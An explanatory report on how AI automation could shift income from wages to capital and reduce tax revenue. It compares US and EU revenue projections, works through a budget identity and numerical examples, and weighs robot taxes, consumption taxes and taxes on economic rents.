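# AI automation and the loss of tax revenue from wages

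## How states depend on taxing wages, and what automation does to that revenue

Most rich states raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. If companies use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that they now pay people to do, part of the income that went to workers will go to owners of capital instead, such as the employer's shareholders or the firms that sell AI. States tax that income more lightly and find the tax harder to collect. Their revenue may then grow more slowly than the economy, or shrink, at a time when more people need support.

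Discussions of the subject often conflate three separate claims: that workers' share of income will fall, that the state's revenue will fall, and that revenue will not cover what the state has to spend. For example, a country's labor share can drop steeply while its government collects more tax than before.

### The taxes and their bases

An income tax falls on what a person receives in a year, including pay, interest, dividends, rent and the profits of a small business. A payroll tax falls on wages alone. Many European countries call it a social contribution, and governments often earmark it for pensions and health care. A corporate tax falls on a company's profit, and a consumption tax, such as a value-added tax (VAT) or a sales tax, falls on what people buy. A tax base is the income, spending or property that a state taxes.

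The labor share is the fraction of an economy's total income paid for work, and the capital share is the rest. In the United States, the labor share stayed largely between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, according to the technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026), which doubts AI will break the pattern. Statisticians differ over how to treat the self-employed, whose income is part pay and part profit, so labor shares from different sources do not match exactly.

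The US federal government depends heavily on taxing wages, though less than one common figure suggests. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a report for the research organization RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) put individual income taxes and payroll taxes at 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024. But the income tax also falls on capital income. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) attribute about 36 percent of federal tax revenue to payroll taxes and 49 percent to the individual income tax, and trace about a fifth of the income tax to business and investment income. Excluding that fifth leaves about three quarters of revenue, which still includes tax on retirement income. In a later RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger (2026) puts the share from wages at about two-thirds, which is the safer number to use.

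In the United Kingdom, income tax and national insurance (the British payroll tax) brought in 42 percent of government revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. The British and American figures are not quite comparable because Britain has a national VAT, while in the United States consumption taxes are mainly state taxes, which the federal figures leave out.

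The tax burden on an individual worker is usually measured by the tax wedge, which is all the taxes on labor that employee and employer pay, minus cash benefits, as a percentage of what the worker costs the employer. OECD's *Taxing Wages 2026* (2026) compares the wedge across mostly rich countries. The OECD average for a single person on the average wage was 35.1 percent in 2025, slightly higher than in 2024.

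### Why wages carry more of the tax

Wages are easy to tax. Employers withhold the tax on payday and report the amount to the tax office, so workers have little chance to hide income or postpone payment. Few people emigrate to save on income tax.

Owners of capital have more ways to delay or reduce their taxes. A shareholder whose shares rise in value usually owes nothing until the sale, which may be decades away, and heirs in the United States generally owe no income tax on gains from before the owner's death. A company can transfer its patents or software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay that subsidiary to use them. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues note in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) that such profit shifting inflates Ireland's measured output. Governments also deliberately keep some taxes on capital low, because taxing the normal return to capital (the return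 just high enough to make an investment worthwhile) discourages investment.

Headline rates are a poor guide to the gap between taxes on labor and capital. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) lists the top US federal rates as 37 percent on labor income, 21 percent on corporate profit and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. A dollar of profit that reaches a top-bracket shareholder as a long-term gain is subject to both capital taxes, which together take about 40 cents, more than the top rate on labor income. But much profit is not taxed as a shareholder's gain, because the company keeps it, the shareholder does not sell, or the shares are held in a retirement account or a charitable endowment.

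The relevant measure is therefore the effective tax rate, which is the tax paid divided by the income it falls on. For the 27 countries of the European Union (EU) in 2023, Bastani and colleagues put this rate at 37.0 percent on labor and 19.6 percent on capital. The difference of 17.4 percentage points is the labor-capital tax gap, which ranges from about 7 points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg to 29 in Slovakia. The capital rate is a rough average. The income used to calculate it includes depreciation, the earnings of the self-employed and the rental value of owner-occupied homes, and the revenue includes property and wealth taxes. The rate would be higher if it were calculated on a company's profit net of depreciation.

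### Where a lost wage goes

A job that costs an employer 100 a year yields the state 37 at the EU's average tax rate on labour. If the employer hands the work to an AI system, that 100 can end up in several places.

Some of the money saved on wages becomes profit. If the AI is cheap and the employer's competitors are slow to adopt it, the employer keeps most of the saving. If one AI company dominates the market, it can charge nearly as much as the worker cost and keep the profit itself. Either way, the state collects corporate tax at once and taxes the shareholder later, if at all. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* points out that corporate tax applies only to what remains after deductions and write-offs, and AI companies can write off a great deal of spending on chips and buildings. Price and Suresh estimate that the US would have to roughly double its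 corporate tax rates to tax this income as heavily as labor.

If the profit from automation goes to a foreign company, the state that taxed the wages may get nothing. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* (Ieong, Saputra and colleagues) considers this likely for most countries because few are home to leading AI developers. The loss includes consumption tax, because foreign owners spend their income elsewhere. A state keeps part of the money if it taxes capital where firms use it, but not if it taxes only its own residents' capital income.

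Competition may instead force firms to pass the saving on to customers through lower prices, which no state taxes. Customers can spend what they save on other things, and if that spending creates new wages or profits, the state can tax those. Ieong and colleagues' claim that such gains escape taxation altogether is therefore too strong as a general rule. But revenue is lost if the spending doesn't create new wages or profits. Price and Suresh warn that if AI is available at close to running cost, AI services could undercut many firms, prices could fall across the economy, and federal revenue could fall with them, even though the country produced as much as before.

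Finally, the worker may find another job. If it pays the same, the state loses only the tax it would have collected during the search, though if enough people are searching at once, the shock to the budget resembles a recession. If the new job pays less, the loss lasts, and tax revenue falls by a larger percentage than pay because income tax rates rise with income. The loss therefore depends partly on which jobs AI takes. Wenger expects highly paid workers such as lawyers, analysts and software developers to be hit hardest, and they pay a large part of the income tax.

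Most households pay for their consumption out of wages, so when the worker finds no comparable job, the household buys less and the state also collects less consumption tax. The state may have to pay benefits too, and their cost depends on the country and on politics. *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, a World Commerce Review article on the US federal budget, says that job losses might add no automatic cost beyond the effects of changes in growth and income distribution, but predicts that they will put policymakers under pressure to create new support.

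### The budget in one line

Bastani and colleagues reduce the question to an identity. Measure everything as a share of value added, which is the sum of all labor and capital income (called output from here on). Then

deficit = E − tL · L − tK · (1 − L) − tC · (1 − E) − R

E is spending on public services such as schools and hospitals, L is the labor share, and tL, tK and tC are the tax rates on labor, capital and private consumption. R is all other taxes minus cash benefits and other spending. The deficit excludes interest on public debt. In the EU data, L is 51.9 percent and E is 18.3 percent. This labor share is lower than the American figures because it counts only employees' pay.

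If the labor share drops by one point and nothing else changes, the state loses the labor tax (tL) on that point of income and gains the capital tax (tK). The deficit grows by the difference between the two, 0.174 percent of output. The model assumes full employment, so the loss comes entirely from income shifting from labor to capital, without any job losses.

Wages may rise even as labor's share of income falls. When a machine takes over a task more cheaply, production costs fall. If investors can supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged return, competition among employers then pushes pay up until the cost advantage is gone. In the central scenario of Bastani and colleagues, wages rise by 2.8 percent and capital income by 23 percent, so labor's share shrinks although every worker earns more. If the capital stock is fixed instead, wages fall.

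### A worked example

If the EU's labor share fell by 15 percentage points, from 51.9 to 36.9 percent, the drop would be twice the range within which the American share moved for seventy years. It would match the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), where output also ends up 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The table applies EU tax rates to this scenario, with amounts as a percentage of the original output.

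| | Before | Labor share down 15 points | Same, output up 10 percent | Same, output up 32 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100 | 110 | 132 |
| Labor income | 51.9 | 36.9 | 40.6 | 48.7 |
| Tax on labor | 19.2 | 13.7 | 15.0 | 18.0 |
| Tax on capital | 9.4 | 12.4 | 13.6 | 16.3 |
| Both taxes | 28.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| Both taxes as a share of current output | 28.6 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

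Without growth, the two taxes bring in 2.6 points less. With 10 percent growth they break even, and with 32 percent they bring in about 20 percent more than before. Consumption tax lowers the break-even point to about 6 percent growth if private consumption keeps its share of output.

In the last column, total labor income is only 6 percent lower than at the start. In the original scenario, which begins with a labor share of 60 percent, it does not fall at all. The economist Tabarrok (2026) emphasizes in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that a smaller share of a larger economy can be the same amount of money. This is reassuring for the budget as a whole, but less so for a pension or health fund that depends on payroll taxes. The fund's income stagnates while the treasury's corporate tax receipts rise sharply, and someone has to decide to transfer the money.

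Whether 34.3 is enough depends on what the state has to pay for. If public spending keeps pace with output, the state is short by 2.6 percent of output however fast the economy grows. One reason to expect spending to keep pace is that the pay of nurses and teachers follows pay elsewhere. Another is that people tend to want more health care and education as they get richer. Other spending can grow more slowly than output. Cash benefits, including pensions, are 17.6 percent of output in the EU. If they rose only with prices and the number of recipients stayed the same, economic growth of 32 percent would reduce them to 13.3 percent of output, which saves more than the two taxes lose. Pensioners would then get none of the gains from AI, and voters might not accept that for long.

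### The limit on raising wage taxes

The simplest remedy would be to tax wages more. In the example, the rate on labor would have to rise from 37 to 44 percent to bring revenue from the two taxes back to 28.6 percent of output, if nobody worked less as a result.

People do respond, and this puts a ceiling on what the tax can raise. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive it as follows. Let a be the capital share, t the tax rate on wages and e the responsiveness of labor supply: when the fraction of pay that people keep falls by 1 percent, they work about e percent less. Less work means less output, but not one for one, because the machines are still there. Total pay falls by only about e(1 − a) percent. Revenue is then proportional to t · (1 − t)^(e(1 − a)), which peaks at a tax rate of 1/(1 + e(1 − a)). Multiplying that rate by the labor share gives the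 most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output:

(1 − a) / (1 + e(1 − a))

With e set at 0.5 for illustration, the ceiling is about 46 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent, 37 percent when it is 45 percent, and 9.5 percent when it is 10 percent. The tax rates needed to reach these ceilings are 77, 82 and 95 percent, respectively.

The ceiling does not constrain revenue much under moderate automation. The EU now raises about 19 percent of output from labor, and on the same assumptions the ceiling would fall to that level only at a labor share of about 21 percent, with a tax rate of 90 percent. The formula matters for transformative AI, meaning machines that can do almost all economically valuable work. Even then, it limits revenue as a share of output, not the amount of money raised. In an economy three times as large, 9.5 percent of output would be worth about as much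 as 28.6 percent is today.

The derivation assumes a flat tax rate, a standard production function (Cobb-Douglas) in which labor's share of income stays the same however much people work, and logarithmic utility, under which each extra unit of consumption is worth less the more a person consumes. It also holds the consumption tax and the capital stock constant. Holding capital constant probably makes the ceiling look too high, since employers can buy more machines when labor becomes more expensive. Acemoglu and colleagues, whom Bastani and colleagues cite, argued in 2020 that the American tax system's bias against labor had already produced more automation than was efficient.

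## How much revenue is at stake: projections and evidence so far

### What has happened so far

There is little sign yet that AI has reduced either the labor share or tax revenue in the United States. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* puts the labor share at 57 percent in 2023, the bottom of its range since the 1950s. But the decline has been slow, averaging 0.1 percent a year, and it began long before companies used AI for office work. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labor market so far as muted, although its use has grown quickly. Reason (2026) reports that companies in some industries are already offering fewer entry-level jobs. Entry-level workers earn little and pay little tax, so losing these jobs would barely reduce revenue at first.

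As Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner note in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), federal revenue has shown no trend over six decades relative to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. This doesn't prove that revenue holds up by itself when the labor share falls, because policymakers have generally acted to keep revenue steady. They might have to do so again.

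Earlier waves of automation had mixed effects on taxes. *Automation and Taxation* (Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis, 2021) studied 19 EU countries from 1995 to 2016 and looked separately at robots and at information and communication technology (ICT), such as computers and software. Before 2008, the spread of robots reduced incomes and tax revenue. ICT reduced employment but raised wages and total labor income, and taxation shifted from capital to labor. After 2008, ICT raised capital income, but neither technology had a detectable effect on taxes.

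AI is more like ICT than like robots, since it is mostly software for office work, and ICT did not erode revenue in this study. But the computers of those years needed people to operate them. An AI system that does a whole job may not raise pay in the same way.

### How far the labor share might fall

Korinek and colleagues model three scenarios up to 2030, without saying how likely each is. With modest change, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, and unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. With substantial change, GDP is 8.3 percent higher. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15 percent a year, and the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent.

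In the extreme scenario, total labor income is about the same as it would have been without AI, but it is distributed differently. Nearly one in five cognitive workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) is unemployed. Those still in work earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI, while workers in all other occupations, such as construction, earn 34 percent more. If the losses fall on the best-paid workers, the government could collect less tax from the same total income.

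The researchers also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI. When they put the median answers into the model, the results were close to the substantial scenario. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so today's quiet labor market is consistent with the early years of any of them. The model excludes rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. If robots later took over physical work too, the pay gains in jobs outside the office might not last.

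### Whether revenue would fall

Most of the projections that include faster growth show revenue rising. Iselin and Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale, an economic policy research center, estimated what current US tax law would collect in 2030. In their rapid scenario, GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year and the labor share falls, Axios reports. Federal revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion (3.3 percent) higher than the Congressional Budget Office projects. In their slow scenario, revenue hardly changes.

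TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* reprints findings that the gain would be roughly twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. The shift toward capital therefore reduces revenue by about as much as the government's net gain. Inequality among workers could raise or lower the gain, since a dollar of pay yields more tax if a high earner receives it. Even the full $216 billion is only about a tenth of the deficit CBO expects for 2030.

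ITIF calculates that the labor share would have to fall about five percentage points in a single year, from 57 to 52 percent, before tax revenue dropped below its starting level. Growth would bring revenue back above the starting level a year later unless the labor share kept falling. To hold revenue down for ten years, the labor share would have to fall to about 21 percent, which ITIF considers close to implausible because displaced workers have always moved into new occupations.

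The model behind these figures is simple. ITIF lets GDP grow at its average rate from 2004 to 2024 and takes revenue as a constant share of GDP. It then subtracts 17 percent, its average tax rate on labor, of whatever income workers have lost. Since revenue is also about 17 percent of GDP, the fall in the labor share that cancels n years of growth at rate g is approximately

1 − 1/(1 + g)^n

ITIF's thresholds are consistent with a growth rate of about 4.5 percent, including inflation. Part of the revenue growth therefore only reflects higher prices, which the government also pays. At 2 percent growth after inflation, an ordinary rate for the United States, the labor share would need to fall only to about 55 percent in the first year, or to 39 percent over ten years, for revenue to drop below its starting level.

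The model also errs in the opposite direction, because it treats income that moves from workers to capital as untaxed. If the government taxes that income at half the rate on labor, as RAND's comparison of corporate and labor taxes suggests, the labor share has to fall twice as far. Over ten years, this correction and the one for inflation nearly cancel, and the threshold returns to about 21 percent.

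ITIF is therefore probably right that federal revenue will not be lower in ten years than it is today. But with both corrections, a faster fall in the labor share, of 15 points over four years, would cancel four years of ordinary revenue growth. That is about the size and speed of the fall in the extreme scenario, where revenue rises only because AI also makes the economy much larger.

But a government that collects as much as it did ten years ago can still be short of money, because the cost of pensions, health care and public salaries grows. ITIF compares revenue with a fixed starting sum, so it answers the claim that revenue will fall, but not the claim that revenue will fall short of spending. If spending keeps pace with GDP, a five-point fall in the labor share leaves a gap of 0.4 to 0.9 percent of GDP every year, depending on whether the government taxes the income that has moved to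 capital.

### If the jobs do not come back

The outlook is worse if wages disappear without much growth to replace them. The RAND report by Price and Suresh examines this risk by varying whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or about what it costs to run their systems. They apply the four combinations to a hypothetical economy in which AI has replaced all human labor, and to a transition in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce. The transition case is close to what RAND expects. In the later brief, Wenger cites an estimate that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work.

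Revenue is highest if displaced workers find similar jobs and AI companies charge monopoly prices, because the government then taxes both the workers' new wages and the companies' new profits. It is lowest if the workers find no jobs and AI is cheap.

Taxes on wages supply about two-thirds of federal revenue, so if 10 percent of wages vanished for good, the government would lose roughly 6.7 percent of its revenue. If all of that pay became profit and the government taxed it at half the rate it taxes wages, the loss would be about 3.3 percent. If AI companies sold at cost and the savings led to no new taxable income, the loss would stay near 6.7 percent. The loss would be larger if the displaced workers earned more than average, as RAND expects, or if their lower spending hurt other businesses, and smaller if the economy grew.

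Cheap AI could lead to deflation (a general fall in prices), which would reduce the government's revenue and some of its costs, but not what it owes on existing debt. Price and Suresh suggest that monetary or fiscal policy could prevent a deflationary spiral, but they warn that such measures could add to the debt.

### Whether revenue would keep up with spending

Faster growth improves the US budget in most projections, but mainly because spending in those projections grows more slowly than the economy. The clearest example comes from Dynan and colleagues, who start from CBO's forecast that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent three decades later, then add further effects of AI to the small boost CBO already includes.

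In the first scenario, AI raises annual growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor and capital) by half a percentage point in most of the private economy. Workers and owners of capital gain in proportion to what they already earn. After 30 years, GDP is 16 percent higher and debt as a share of GDP is 39 percentage points lower than in CBO's forecast.

Only 2 of those 39 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Growth pushes some people into higher tax brackets, but after 30 years this adds 0.14 percent of GDP to annual revenue. Another 7 points come from the combined effect of a larger economy, which makes existing debt easier to carry, and higher interest rates, which make it more expensive. The other 30 points come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP.

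Some of this restraint follows from current law. Social Security, the US public pension, ties a new retiree's benefit to wages but then raises it only with prices, so older pensioners fall behind workers when wages grow faster than prices. Fewer people also qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, when incomes rise.

Other savings come from the forecasting method. Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year for purposes such as defense, education and transport, is projected to fall from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent by 2056, but it has kept pace with GDP in recent decades. If all spending other than interest differed from CBO's forecast by the same percentage as GDP, about 9 of the 39 points would remain.

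Interest rates also affect the debt. Dynan and colleagues follow CBO in assuming that rates rise by about as much as productivity growth does. If rates did not rise, debt would be a further 12 points lower. Fortune (2026) lists higher rates among the costs of an AI boom in its account of an earlier study by the Budget Lab at Yale. In that study's best case, productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year without mass unemployment, and debt levels off as a share of GDP, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). If many people lose their jobs and the government supports them, the budget still improves, but by less.

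The fourth scenario of Dynan and colleagues is harsher on workers. Productivity growth rises by one percentage point, the number of workers falls by 6 percent, and the richest fifth of the population receives all the additional income as owners of capital. Debt still ends up at about 126 percent of GDP, 49 percentage points lower than in CBO's forecast. If the government taxed the additional income at 25.9 percent instead of 15 percent, debt would be 94 points lower.

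Gordon and Patel observe in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that debt falls most in the scenario where income shifts from labor to capital. But that scenario also has twice as much additional productivity growth as the first scenario, and the extra half point reduces debt by only another 10 points. So the result does not mean that a shift toward capital is good for the budget.

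Dynan and colleagues also leave out the tax the government loses when existing wages become capital income. If the 6 percent of workers who lose their jobs earned average pay, about 3.4 percent of GDP would move from wages to capital. At the two tax rates above, the annual loss would grow to nearly 0.4 percent of GDP and add about 6 points to the debt over 30 years, before interest. Most of the 49 points would remain. But if the labor share fell by 15 points, the annual loss would be about 1.6 percent of GDP.

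In the EU, where governments pay for most health care and education, the effect on the budget also depends on spending. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, capital takes over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services, and each automated task initially costs 20 percent less. Output grows by 12 percent. If public services expand to meet rising demand, the deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of output, even though revenue also rises.

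Almost all of that increase comes from income shifting from labor to capital, which is taxed more lightly. Rising wages also make public services, which use a lot of labor, more expensive relative to other goods, but this adds less than 0.1 point. The deficit grows even if automation advances as fast in public services as in the private sector. It grows over three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in the Netherlands or Luxembourg, mainly because Slovakia and Greece have a wider gap between labor and capital taxes.

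If governments instead freeze the amount of public services, the deficit falls by 1.5 percent of output. Services can grow by 7.3 percent without enlarging the deficit, which is less than the 11.3 percent that people would want. Governments could also save on cash benefits by raising them only in line with prices or wages. The savings would more than cover the larger deficit in every EU-wide scenario in the study. However, the scenarios do not include unemployment, which would increase the number of people who need benefits.

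If foreign investors supply all the additional capital, the deficit rises even with frozen services, so the improvement from freezing them disappears.

### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main projections. Each assumes that tax rates stay as they are.

| Projection | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab at Yale, in TaxProf Blog | US, 2030; rapid growth, falling labor share | Revenue up to 3.3 percent higher than in CBO's forecast |
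| Dynan and colleagues, gains shared | US, 30 years; productivity growth up 0.5 points | Debt 39 points of GDP lower than in CBO's forecast |
| Dynan and colleagues, gains to capital | US, 30 years; productivity growth up 1 point, 6 percent fewer workers | Debt 49 points of GDP lower than in CBO's forecast |
| Bastani and colleagues, services follow demand | EU; output up 12 percent | Deficit nearly 1 point of output higher |
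| Bastani and colleagues, services frozen | EU; output up 14 percent | Deficit 1.5 points of output lower |
| ITIF | US, 10 years; growth includes inflation, no tax on income that moves to capital | Revenue below its starting level only if the labor share falls to about 21 percent |
| Price and Suresh | US; AI displaces 10 percent or all of the workforce | Higher corporate tax receipts do not make up for the lost tax on wages |

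Some of the disagreement is about what to compare revenue with. In the Yale projection, revenue is $216 billion higher than in a forecast with little AI, but lower by about the same amount than it would be if the economy grew equally fast and workers kept their share of income.

The American and European results look contradictory mainly because the researchers make different assumptions about public spending. Dynan and colleagues assume that much of it grows more slowly than GDP, while Bastani and colleagues assume in their main case that public services grow with demand. When Bastani and colleagues hold services constant, they also find that the budget improves.

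The studies also differ in how much growth accompanies the loss of labor income. At EU tax rates, output must grow by about an additional 0.7 percent to make up the revenue lost when the labor share falls by one percentage point. Output grows by 2 to 3 percent for each point lost in the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, and by about 2 percent in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, so revenue rises in both. Revenue would fall if companies used AI to replace workers at only a small saving, since the economy would grow little.

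The researchers differ most in how capable they assume AI will become, and how soon. In Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario, AI adds about one percentage point to annual growth over 30 years and puts 6 percent of workers out of work. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. Price and Suresh also consider an economy that needs no human labor.

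## Taxes proposed to replace revenue from wages

### The case for taxing robots

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the best-known case for a robot tax in an interview with the news site Quartz (Delaney, 2017). He argued that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income and payroll taxes on it, so a robot that does the same work should face a similar tax. The government could spend the money on work that needs human empathy, such as caring for the elderly or teaching smaller classes. Gates also welcomed a tax that would slow automation somewhat, because governments would have time to learn how to help the places it hits hardest.

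One argument for taxing robots that replace workers is that the government keeps its revenue whether or not the tax deters the employer, because either the worker stays and goes on paying tax or the robot's owner pays instead. But a tax at the worker's full rate would often raise more than the government had lost, since the employer already owes corporate tax on the money it saves and the worker may find another job. Whenever the tax deters a purchase, the economy also loses what the robot would have saved.

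### How tax law favors machines

In *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018) argue that tax law already pushes companies to automate. Suppose a worker costs $45,000 and a robot that does the same work costs $50,000. If tax breaks reduce the robot's cost to $40,000, the company buys the robot, even though it uses $5,000 more in resources. Abbott and Bogenschneider want the tax system to be at least neutral, so that companies automate only when the machine is cheaper before tax.

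The most obvious tax advantage of machines over workers is that nobody pays payroll tax on them. In the United States, the taxes for Social Security and Medicare (public health insurance for older people) add up to 15.3 percent of most workers' pay, and the employer pays half. Consumption taxes also favor machines, because workers need enough pay to cover the tax on what they buy, while companies can often buy machinery free of sales tax or reclaim the VAT.

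Accelerated depreciation, which lets a company deduct most of a machine's price in the first years, is a weaker example. Abbott and Bogenschneider compare a $100,000 robot, for which the company deducts half the price in the first year, with $100,000 of wages that it deducts evenly over seven years. But the company also pays those wages over seven years and deducts each payment when it is made. The robot is treated as favorably as the wages only if the company can deduct the whole price at once. The rule becomes a subsidy when the company borrows to buy the robot and also deducts the interest. Korinek and Lockwood note that the effective tax rate on the investment can then fall below zero.

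Estimated tax rates support the claim that the US tax code favors automation over labor. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that the United States taxes labor at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000 and 10 percent in the 2010s, then fell to 5 percent after a 2017 law cut the corporate tax rate and let companies deduct equipment faster. Congress began to phase out the faster deduction in 2023 but restored it in full in 2025, so later law has not removed the bias.

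Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital, and that switching to them would raise employment by 4 percent. They assume that the supply of capital responds to taxes about as much as the supply of labor does, and the result depends on how much people reduce their saving when the government taxes capital. In a published comment, the economist Eric Zwick points to estimates of capital's response that are roughly ten or more times higher, which would make heavy taxes on capital much less attractive. He also notes that companies that bought more equipment because they could deduct its cost sooner increased their total pay. The evidence that the United States taxes machines more lightly than workers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it should tax machines more heavily.

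### Five ways to restore the balance

Abbott and Bogenschneider propose five instruments, which governments could combine.

| Instrument | How it would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deductions | Highly automated companies lose some of their deductions and sales-tax exemptions for machines | Officials have to measure automation, and investment may move abroad |
| Automation tax | Companies pay more if they lay off workers because of automation | Companies may rush to lay off workers before the law takes effect |
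| Tax breaks for employing people | The employer's payroll tax ends, and companies can deduct future wages early | Social Security runs short of money sooner |
| Corporate self-employment tax | Companies with high profits relative to their payroll pay a substitute for payroll tax | Profitable companies pay even if they never replaced anyone |
| Higher corporate tax rate | All companies pay more on their profits | Deductions for machines become more valuable, which encourages automation |

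Ending the employer's payroll tax would tax workers and machines more equally, but the government would lose a large source of income and need another of the five proposals to replace it.

The automation tax copies a system that many US states use for unemployment insurance, in which companies with more layoffs pay higher contributions. It would miss a new company that relies on AI from the start and has nobody to lay off. The corporate self-employment tax would reach that company once it made a profit. The author William Meisel had earlier proposed a tax based on a company's revenue, instead of its profit, relative to its number of employees. Abbott and Bogenschneider reject this because it would hit discount retailers, which sell a lot but earn little on each sale.

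### Objections to robot taxes

*The Robotic Revolution* (Kisska-Schulze and Mock, 2021) argues that lawmakers cannot define a robot for tax purposes because its characteristics are too unclear. AI makes this harder, since the same program can replace one worker and help another. Governments could avoid having to define a robot by taxing profits relative to payroll or by ending tax breaks for all equipment, but both would also burden companies whose machines make their workers more productive.

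Another objection to a robot tax is based on a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. It holds that a government that can freely tax what consumers buy should not tax the inputs companies use in production. A robot tax leads some companies to choose a more expensive method, so the country produces less from the same resources. A tax on consumption could raise the same money without that loss.

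Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), Thuemmel (2023), and Costinot and Werning argue that a modest or temporary robot tax can make sense if the government can't directly compensate workers who lose out. Tax officials can see that someone's income is low but not whether a robot is the reason, so they can't direct compensation to those workers. A robot tax helps them by slowing the spread of robots, which supports the pay of workers who compete with robots.

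Acemoglu and colleagues defend a tax on automation for a different reason. If a machine does a task only slightly more cheaply than a person, automating it saves the economy almost nothing, but the displaced worker may stay unemployed. In their model, a government that cannot change its taxes on labor and capital should tax automation at about 10 percent. Companies would then automate a task only if that cut its cost by more than the tax rate, and employment would rise by 1.1 percent. If the government could set both taxes at their best levels, it would need no automation tax.

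This tax would apply only to tasks in which people still have an advantage relative to machines, not to all robots. The economist Lawrence Katz, in another published comment, doubts that tax officials could tell which investments affect which tasks, and expects companies to relabel their equipment. Katz also cites French evidence that automation increased employment in industries facing foreign competition. Taxing automation in those industries could therefore eliminate jobs that the tax was meant to protect.

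These replies justify slowing automation for a time, but they do not show that a robot tax could permanently replace the revenue from wages. Korinek and Lockwood add that steering companies toward technology that helps workers becomes ineffective once labor has lost most of its value.

South Korea's 2017 measure, often called the first robot tax, was much milder than any of these proposals. Companies could subtract 3 to 7 percent of the cost of automation equipment from their corporate tax, and the government announced a cut of up to two percentage points in that credit, according to Abbott and Bogenschneider. The cut would raise the cost of a machine after the credit by about 2 percent at most, and South Korea would still subsidize automation.

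### Taxing consumption and economic rents

Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages in what governments should tax as AI takes over more work. In the first, machines do a growing share of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Wage taxes can raise less as labor's share of income falls, so governments would rely more on taxing consumption and economic rents. They would leave the normal return to capital largely untaxed.

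The argument begins with a household's budget over its lifetime. Let W be its wages, A the wealth it already owns and C its consumption before tax, with future amounts converted to today's value. Under a constant consumption tax at rate t, and leaving aside any payments from the state,

(1 + t) · C = W + A

Dividing both sides by 1 + t shows that the household can buy exactly as much as it could if the government instead taxed its wages and existing wealth at a rate of t/(1 + t). A 25 percent consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a 20 percent tax on both.

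Like a wage tax, a consumption tax at a constant rate does not reduce the return on saving. For example, a worker earns 100, saves it for a year at 5 percent interest and then spends it. With a 25 percent consumption tax, the 105 buys goods worth 84 before tax. With a 20 percent wage tax, the worker saves 80, which also grows to 84. A tax on interest, by contrast, would reduce the return and discourage saving. A consumption tax also affects saving if people expect the rate to rise, because they will spend sooner.

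Someone who already has savings of 100 when the tax begins can then buy goods worth only 80. If the tax is unexpected, this loss does not discourage saving, because the saving has already happened. The tax reaches the wealth of capital owners, which a wage tax misses, but it also falls on pensioners who already paid income tax on the wages they saved.

Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all US federal, state and local taxes. This assumes that total tax revenue stays at a quarter of GDP and that consumption is two-thirds of GDP.

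Taxing economic rents would raise further money without discouraging investment. Rents may come from land, radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can copy, or monopoly profits in the AI industry. One way to tax them is to let companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, but not the interest on their loans. Suppose the tax rate is 20 percent and the normal return is 5 percent. An investment of 100 reduces the company's tax by 20 now. If it returns 105 a year later, the company pays 21, which is worth 20 today, so the government collects nothing overall. If it returns 200, the company pays 40, and the government gains.

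A tax on economic rents works only if the government also refunds tax to companies that make losses. A more difficult problem is that a large profit may be the reward for a risk that ruined other companies. Taxing that profit heavily, as if it were a rent, would discourage future risky investments.

### Limits of a consumption tax

A consumption tax raises nothing until people spend, so if the owners of AI companies reinvest their profits for decades, the government has to wait that long to tax them. In theory it loses nothing by waiting, because the untaxed money earns a return and the eventual tax payment grows with it. But the government would have to borrow in the meantime, and owners who already have all they want may never spend most of their wealth.

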